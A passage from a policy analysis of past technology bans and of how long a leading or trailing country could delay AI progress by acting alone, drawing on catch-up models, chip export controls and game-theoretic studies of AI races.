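The threat of punishment plausibly explains North Korea's restrictions, since few people there dare to defy the state. But South Africa's government delayed television for at least 15 years with almost no enforcement, while many companies ignored France's encryption rules even though the country had a capable police force. Regulators can also keep a restriction going without much political will. AI Impacts points out that they get blamed for approving something harmful but get little blame for blocking something useful.

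Delays tended to be long when the government both controlled something users needed and objected to the use itself. No single factor separates long delays from short ones as well as this combination. Apart from the uncertain Ottoman case, five restrictions in the table caused delays of ten years or more. European governments could inspect fields, Soviet officials could lock up copiers, and the other three governments controlled transmitters or network gateways. In most of these cases, no safety measure would have satisfied the authorities. China is a partial exception, since a foreign company could apply to operate there if it accepted censorship.

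Some restrictions ended or eased once the authorities had roughly what they had asked for. Saudi Arabia wanted filters, the American aviation agency wanted flight rules, biologists wanted safer laboratories, and Italy wanted better privacy notices. None of these delays lasted much longer than three years. France objected to secret messages that it could not read, but it had no control over copies of the software.

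Cuba and Myanmar don't fit this pattern well. Both governments controlled the networks and kept most people off them for years, but the estimated delays are only two to seven years because poverty would have kept many people offline anyway.

Control over something users need and the government's aim seem to matter most to how long a restriction lasts. Demand, substitutes and punishment seem to come next, followed by the number of suppliers and military value. This ranking is rough because there are so few cases, and several of the internet cases come from the same years, so they are not independent tests. Knowing how long a ban lasted can also easily bias judgments of how determined the government was.

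### Is restraint rare or just easy to overlook?

Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) argues that states and inventors have held back from useful technologies more often than people think. Japan's Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms for about 250 years. States gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. In England, investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

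Maas's list covers more than successful bans because he counts delays from many causes, including bureaucratic infighting. It includes the Soviet national computer network, which ministries and factory managers resisted for their own reasons. He also lists early electric cars, which he says lost out because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, though poor batteries are at least as likely an explanation. He acknowledges that motives are often hard to separate and that some projects ended because they seemed unworkable or too expensive.

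In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) are more sceptical about restraint, arguing that a technology able to multiply a country's output gives people and governments strong reasons to evade or repeal restrictions on it. They found no compelling evidence that states could have done more than delay the technologies behind earlier economic revolutions. Their main example is England's attempt to keep its industrial machinery and skilled workers from leaving the country.

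From 1719 Parliament punished people who recruited British artisans for foreign employers, and later acts banned the export of many tools and machines. During the wars with France, an exporter risked a £200 fine and a year in prison. Even so, about 1,000 British artisans and manufacturers moved to France between 1710 and 1800, and fishermen smuggled machines across the Channel. The controls became increasingly contradictory and hard to enforce, as *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) shows from the records of the Board of Trade, which helped coordinate them. Parliament let artisans emigrate in 1824 and lifted the machinery controls in 1843.

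This example is weak evidence about domestic restrictions, because British factories were free to use the machines. The controls may still have caused some delay abroad. French ironmaking was probably still about 35 years behind Britain's around 1817. War and blockade must have caused part of that lag, and the share due to the controls is unknown.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that governments can delay a technology but argue that they cannot prevent one that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They consider nuclear power a poor test of this claim because coal and gas can replace it. They say human cloning would take decades or longer to give a country an advantage.

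Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that nothing could disprove this argument. Its supporters can say that a technology's advantage was decisive if people develop it and wasn't decisive if nobody does. To test the argument, someone would have to estimate a technology's value before knowing whether it spread.

Maas and his critics disagree more about whether a technology can be stopped permanently than about whether it can be delayed, and a delay of 10 to 20 years is compatible with both positions. The table can't show whether a state could hold back a technology that multiplies output, because none of the technologies in it clearly multiplied output on its own within a few decades.

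Selection bias can make restraint look either rarer or more common than it is. Maas points out that people remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they never built, so successful restraint may leave few traces. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone passed up a valuable technology, so it cannot show how often restraint fails. If states tried to hold back 100 technologies and succeeded with 20, a list of the 20 successes would look impressive, and so would a list of 20 of the 80 failures.

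The table has similar gaps. Historians are more likely to write about a famous ban than about one that officials dropped after a month. Restrictions still in force have not reached their final length, so some of the longest delays will grow. A fairer test would start with technologies chosen without regard to bans, such as the 15 that Comin and Hobijn studied, and then record which states restricted each one and for how long.

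### What happens after a restriction ends?

A technology might leap forward after a pause if its components kept improving during it. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for such leaps in several hundred graphs of technical progress and found only one close match, the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and it did not properly resume until 1963. By then private buyers could get jet engines, and the record rose quickly for two years but did not quite return to its earlier trend.

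AI Impacts suggests that such leaps are rare because investors and skilled workers leave a field during a ban, component makers have less reason to improve their products if the ban removes a major customer, and governments seldom lift a ban completely. As an example of the last reason, it cites recombinant DNA, where laboratories faced stricter rules after the pause than before it. AI Impacts does not say how many of the graphs it searched contained a pause imposed from outside, so the search shows that leaps are uncommon but not how often a pause leads to one.

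These graphs mostly track the best performance or the cost of a technology. A country that ends a domestic restriction is in a better position, because it can import what other countries developed during the restriction. Comin and colleagues found that differences between countries in the use of a typical technology shrank by an average of 4% a year. At that rate, half of a gap closes in about 17 years. The gaps closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

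Japan was slow to adopt steamships but caught up after a new government came to power in the 1860s. It then took up other nineteenth-century technologies about as quickly as other countries that are rich today, according to Comin and Hobijn. It later adopted a new steelmaking process five years sooner than those countries did on average. Its income caught up more slowly, with output per person rising from 42% of the average for those countries in 1870 to only 56% in 1920.

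How quickly a country catches up also depends on what replaces the restriction. Mobile phones spread much faster in Myanmar, which let in competing foreign companies, than in Cuba, which kept its state monopoly.

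## How much time could one country gain by slowing AI on its own?

If only the United States halted its most advanced AI development, the world's best models would probably stop improving for about four to 12 months, until Chinese developers caught up. A country that trails in AI could keep its own people from using AI for longer, but doing so would have almost no effect on how good the best models are.

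### Slowing use and slowing the frontier

Limiting the use of AI at home resembles most of the historical cases, in which a country that was not leading in a technology restricted it while others kept improving it.

A leading country that slows frontier AI, the most capable models in existence, is in a different position because, while it keeps its lead, no other country has the better models either. People everywhere have to wait, and no country has those models ready to supply when the restriction ends.

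A country could also restrict the use of AI without restricting its development, or the reverse. Companies could still train better models for foreign customers under a ban on chatbots, and a limit on training would let people keep using the models they already have.

The closest precedent for a leader acting alone is the American limit on stem cell funding, because the recombinant DNA pause was worldwide.

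### What a government could restrict, and what would leak abroad

Chips and data centres are the easiest part of the AI industry to find. *The Closing Window* (2026), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. The institute is a Californian nonprofit that favours an international halt. According to Barnett, relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips, measured by performance, and a few factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips.

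A local restriction on data centres mostly moves them elsewhere. On 14 July 2026 New York became the first American state to pause new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts of electricity (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). Fourteen state legislatures have considered restrictions. New York's pause lasts up to a year and is meant to protect the environment and the power grid (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). By December a stricter law was on its way to the governor (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, 2026). Companies can still build in other states, so the pause probably does very little to slow frontier AI. A national pause would also send some projects abroad.

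Large training runs are also concentrated in a few companies. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, although a few chips can run the finished model. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), five to ten companies in the United States build such systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Inspectors could plausibly monitor so few companies, but a company might train its models in another country instead.

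Training will also become easier to hide. Engineers are learning to split a training run among several smaller sites. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to estimates that Barnett cites. A run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 33,000 a year later at the slow rate and about 1,700 at the fast one.

AI services are easy to block because few companies run the leading ones, as Italy's order against ChatGPT showed. Users would turn to VPNs or foreign services, and some of the revenue would go abroad. Blocking services might speed up frontier research for a while, because companies could move chips from serving customers to research.

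*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes slowing the arrival of new models while letting people keep using AI. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, and publish most of that research. That would leave at most 5% for improving their models, though they could keep earning money from AI.

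A company cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, although the release itself is visible. Barnett puts the size of the top models at about one terabyte, small enough for an ordinary hard drive. A ban on new releases would keep some knowledge from foreign developers, but the best open-weight models are Chinese, and the ban would not remove them.

Research is the hardest to control because ideas travel in papers, conversations and people's heads. Barnett thinks fairly few researchers could meaningfully advance the frontier, so a government could keep track of them and interview them about their work. But some could move to a country that doesn't cooperate. Tracking researchers would also matter less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

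Barnett rates better algorithms and the creation or release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of chips as difficult to reverse. If a government waits, its easiest option, controlling large data centres, might therefore no longer restrain the most dangerous systems.

### How large is the American lead?

Estimates of the American lead over China range from about three to eight months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) used benchmark scores to estimate that the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, was about three months behind the best public closed models. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated the lead at four to eight months.

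Raschka's figure could understate the lead, since it leaves out unreleased American models. Developers can also tune models to do well on benchmarks. But Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, so the true lead could be shorter than the August estimate.

The time gained by a halt may differ from the country's lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, thought the nearest Chinese company might take around six months to catch up if the United States paused. The AI Futures Project expects about a year, because much of China's progress comes from American work. Chinese companies use algorithms that Americans discovered and train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), so they would have less to copy if American progress stopped.

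### How long would a halted leader stay ahead?

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, built a model of this process. A follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader:

follower's monthly progress = a + δG

G is the gap in capability between the two countries, and a is the progress the follower makes through its own research. δ is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, which Gan sets at 0.106.

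If the leader halts and the follower does no research of its own, about 28% of the gap remains after 12 months (e^(−0.106 × 12)). The follower would keep getting closer but never fully catch up, because it would have less to learn each month.

At the start of the halt, the follower closes about 10.6% of the gap a month by learning and another 2.4% through its own research, so learning supplies 81% of its progress. Once the gap has halved, learning closes only 5.3% of the original gap a month. Meanwhile, the follower's own research speeds up, because Gan assumes that its computing power keeps growing and that better models help with research. The follower starts six months behind and catches up after 12 months.

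The 12-month figure is an assumption that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, which judged that China would need "approximately a year" to catch up with a halted United States. The group gave no calculation for this estimate. Gan then chose values for a and δ that reproduce both the 12 months and the six-month lead, so the model's output is not evidence that a halt would gain a year.

It does show what would have to be true for the estimate to be right. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt and its own research continues at a constant speed, Gan's equations simplify to:

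T = L × (−ln(1 − d) / d)

The table gives T, the number of months the follower needs to catch up. L is the leader's lead in months, and d is the share of the follower's progress that comes from learning.

| Lead before the halt | No learning from the leader | Half of progress from learning | Four-fifths from learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 months | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| 8 months | 8 | 11 | 16 |

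The one-year estimate therefore holds only if the leader is six months ahead and the follower gets 81% of its progress from the leader, or if the lead is longer and the follower learns less. Gan acknowledges that the 81% figure follows from the other assumptions and was not measured. With Raschka's three-month lead, even a follower that learned that much would catch up in six months.

The time would be shorter still if the follower had as much computing power as the leader. In Gan's version of this case, the follower closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months, even though it learns nothing from the leader. It takes less than six months because the follower has the leader's current computing power, which is more than the leader had when it made the same progress. For a three-month gap, the same equation gives 2.6 months.

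### Chip controls and security could lengthen the lead

China probably has far less computing power than the United States. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so he has an interest in strict controls on chip sales.

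American export controls are meant to preserve this advantage. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad that they could not legally buy.

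The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China despite the earlier controls, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is 30 times the power demand at which New York's pause begins to apply. The new rule gives data centres until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers, so it is too early to tell how well it works.

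In Gan's model, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving δ, for example by better protecting against theft and copying, lengthens it to 14.9. Security may therefore gain more time than chip controls, but Gan did not estimate how hard either change would be to achieve.

### Why a 12-month halt might delay later models by only five months

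A halt delays some levels of AI capability more than others, just as a ban can delay early and late users by different amounts. In Gan's scenario, the leader moving at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Suppose the leader halts for the first 12 months but keeps installing chips. Gan assumes that its computing power doubles every six months, so it restarts with four times as much. According to Gan's equations, it reaches the final level in month 23, only about five months late. If its computing power had stayed the same during the halt, the delay would have been the full 12 months.

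A pause on research gains more time if the country also stops building data centres. But the follower's computing power would keep growing, so the leader would lose part of its hardware advantage.

A steady slowdown can gain more time than a short halt. By the same equations, if the leader spent 5% of its computing power on capability research instead of 50%, it would reach the final level in month 33, a delay of 15 months. It would stay ahead throughout, although at the narrowest point it could stop for only 4.5 months before the follower caught up. If the leader spent only 0.85%, the follower would catch up just as the leader reached the final level, in month 47.

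Those longer delays require a very weak follower. Gan assumes the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed when both have reached the same capability. If China's research is stronger, a leader that slows down loses its lead sooner. The AI Futures Project thinks slowing down at home can gain a country "at most a year or so".

### Would the extra time make AI safer?

The main argument for a country slowing AI on its own is that it gives researchers more time to make AI safe. Gan uses an AI Futures Project scenario in which full-speed development in the leading country carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a follower also races, the chance rises to 80%. If the leader pauses for 12 months and uses the time for safety research, the chance falls to 29%. If companies spend the pause only serving customers, it is still 71%.

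These percentages come from assumptions about how dangerous AI is, so they are only useful for comparing policies. In that comparison, how companies use the pause appears to matter more than the pause itself.

Gan also assumes that the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches the final level, for example because its AI can defend against the other country's systems. Without that assumption, the follower still builds equally dangerous AI, and the chance of catastrophe is 99% if both race and 94% if the leader pauses for 12 months. The safety argument for slowing down alone therefore depends heavily on whether the first country to finish can protect everyone else.

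Another argument is that a pause would leave foreign developers with less to copy or steal. American companies are far from being able to keep out government hackers, according to the AI Futures Project, so China could get very powerful models soon after they are built. A pause would give the companies time to improve their security before building such models. It would mainly protect future models, because it can't take back knowledge that has already spread.

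Critics reply that the leading country would lose its advantage. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that a unilateral ban on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The AI Futures Project answers that the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. That would work only if American officials noticed in time, which they might not if a Chinese company kept its best model secret. American companies would also need time to restart, and politicians might hesitate to end a popular safety rule.

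Some slowdowns could increase the risk. The AI Futures Project would prefer to slow most at high capability levels, where it expects the greatest danger and where better AI could help with safety research. Gan tested two rules that slow development in this way, a monthly limit on risk and a requirement to use only older models for research. Both made the leader's own development safer when the follower was ignored, but when the follower was racing, they raised the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97% and 87% respectively, because the follower caught up just when both countries' systems were most dangerous.

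This disagreement about timing depends partly on security. The AI Futures Project concedes that spending more time at lower capability levels might be better if rivals can easily steal or copy models. But slowing down early uses up part of the lead before the most dangerous period begins.

Companies and researchers might move abroad to escape the restrictions. An AI company is harder to move than a software company because it needs so many chips, and the November chip rule shows that the American government can regulate some data centres in other countries. Individual researchers could leave much more easily. If they joined a Chinese company, they would bring knowledge that might have taken the company months to work out.

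The public would also have to wait for better AI. Scher and colleagues favour an international halt but concede that it would give up useful capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. People could still use existing models, so the loss from a one-year halt would be a year of improvements. Some medical discoveries could come too late for some patients. This loss is harder to estimate than the harm from blocking a product people already use, because nobody knows what the missing models would have done.

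Some researchers think governments can prepare to slow AI without slowing it yet. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) advise against heavy regulation in the short term but want governments to build the capacity to regulate well later. Barnett recommends tracking chips, developing ways to monitor how data centres use them, and requiring companies to report what their models can do. These measures would cost less than a halt, but they would not gain any time by themselves.

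### Would the rival slow down too?

A country that slowed AI on its own would gain far more time if it persuaded its rival to slow down too. The AI Futures Project thinks China might follow an American example because China also wants AI development to be safe. The project estimates that international agreements could gain years and perhaps decades.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to show when slowing AI would be in both countries' interest. In its model, two countries each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing makes a country more likely to win, but a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which would harm both countries equally. This harm is C, on a scale where the benefit of winning safely is 1.

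A country does better by pausing than by racing if C is at least:

- (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1, when its rival pauses
- (sW / (1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1, when its rival races

W is how much better it is to win than to lose, and s is the chance that a country that races and wins keeps control, which is 85%. B measures how much racing improves the chance of winning, and q is the rival's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. In one of the paper's examples, the loser gets nothing (W = 1) and B is 1.5. The table shows what the two countries would do in that example.

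| | Low C | Middle range | High C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals | Below 1.6: both race | 1.6 to 8.9: each does what it expects the other to do | Above 8.9: both pause |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning | Below 1.4: both race | 1.4 to 3.6: the leader pauses and the follower races | Above 3.6: both pause |

A unilateral pause could be a useful signal between equal rivals in the middle range, since each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. If losing control would be about twice as bad as winning is good, a clear leader does best to pause even though the follower will keep racing. If it would be more than 3.6 times as bad, the leader's pause makes it worthwhile for the follower to pause too.

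Cooperation is easier when winning brings less of an advantage over losing. If the loser got 30% of the winner's benefit, equal rivals could settle on a mutual pause once C exceeded 0.8.

These thresholds assume that both governments see the same danger, but in practice each would act on its own estimate. If American leaders put C at 5 and Chinese leaders at 1, an American pause would not persuade China to stop. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern about losing control has grown since 2023, but most of their evidence is Western, including polls in which Americans expressed concern about AI. Roussel and colleagues also treat the race as a single decision, although governments could start, stop and respond to each other.

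China might also doubt that the American pause would last. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study the related problem of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A promise that is credible today may not be once AI makes the country much more powerful or a new government takes office. A pause has an advantage over such a promise because rivals can observe part of it, such as idle data centres. But the United States could still restart, and the chips it had installed during the pause would let it move faster than before.

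If both countries agreed to pause, they would have to keep monitoring each other, because computing power would keep growing and a country that cheated later could advance faster. In Gan's example, a follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, while one that began cheating two years into the pause would need only 5.7 months. With Gan's assumed payoffs and monitoring costs, both countries would find the agreement worthwhile for about 19 months. Halving the monitoring costs would extend that to nearly 32 months, while doubling them would prevent any agreement.

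### Estimates for a leader and a follower

The table gives estimates for late 2026. They assume that the restrictions work as intended and that no other country joins.

| Policy | Main assumptions | Delay at the world frontier | Delay in use at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader halts frontier development | Lead of 3 to 6 months; half to four-fifths of the follower's progress comes from the leader | 4–12 months | 4–12 months for better models, none for existing ones |
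| Leader halts, but the follower has as much computing power | Lead of 3 to 6 months; the follower learns nothing from the leader | 3–4 months | 3–4 months for better models, none for existing ones |
| Follower halts frontier development | The leader continues at the same speed | Almost none | Almost none if people can use foreign models |
| Follower blocks one AI service | Similar services stay available | None | Weeks at most |
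| Follower licenses AI services | Domestic companies can make good substitutes | None | 3–6 months at first |
| Follower bans all capable AI | The state controls networks and large data centres, and punishes users | Almost none | As long as the ban lasts for most people |

A country leading in AI is more likely to gain time at the lower end of the four-to-12-month range if its true lead is close to Raschka's three-month figure. Reaching the upper end would require a lead of about six months and heavy dependence on American research. The gain would shrink if companies moved their work abroad. If computing power kept growing, later models would also be delayed by less time than the halt lasted.

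A follower would find a total ban much harder to enforce than Italy's order against one company. A business could run an open-weight model on its own chips without an internet connection. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 high-end chips at about $500,000 in 2025, which many companies could afford. Individuals could use smaller models on ordinary computers. The ban would therefore hold back large organisations, which inspectors can visit, more than people willing to break the rules in private.

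A few countries that do not lead in AI could still slow frontier AI development because they make equipment that every leading developer depends on. The Netherlands, for example, has ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. If the Netherlands stopped exporting these machines, chip factories could keep using the ones they already had, so the effect on AI would build up slowly. Such an export control would affect both American and Chinese developers only if the Dutch government applied it to both countries.
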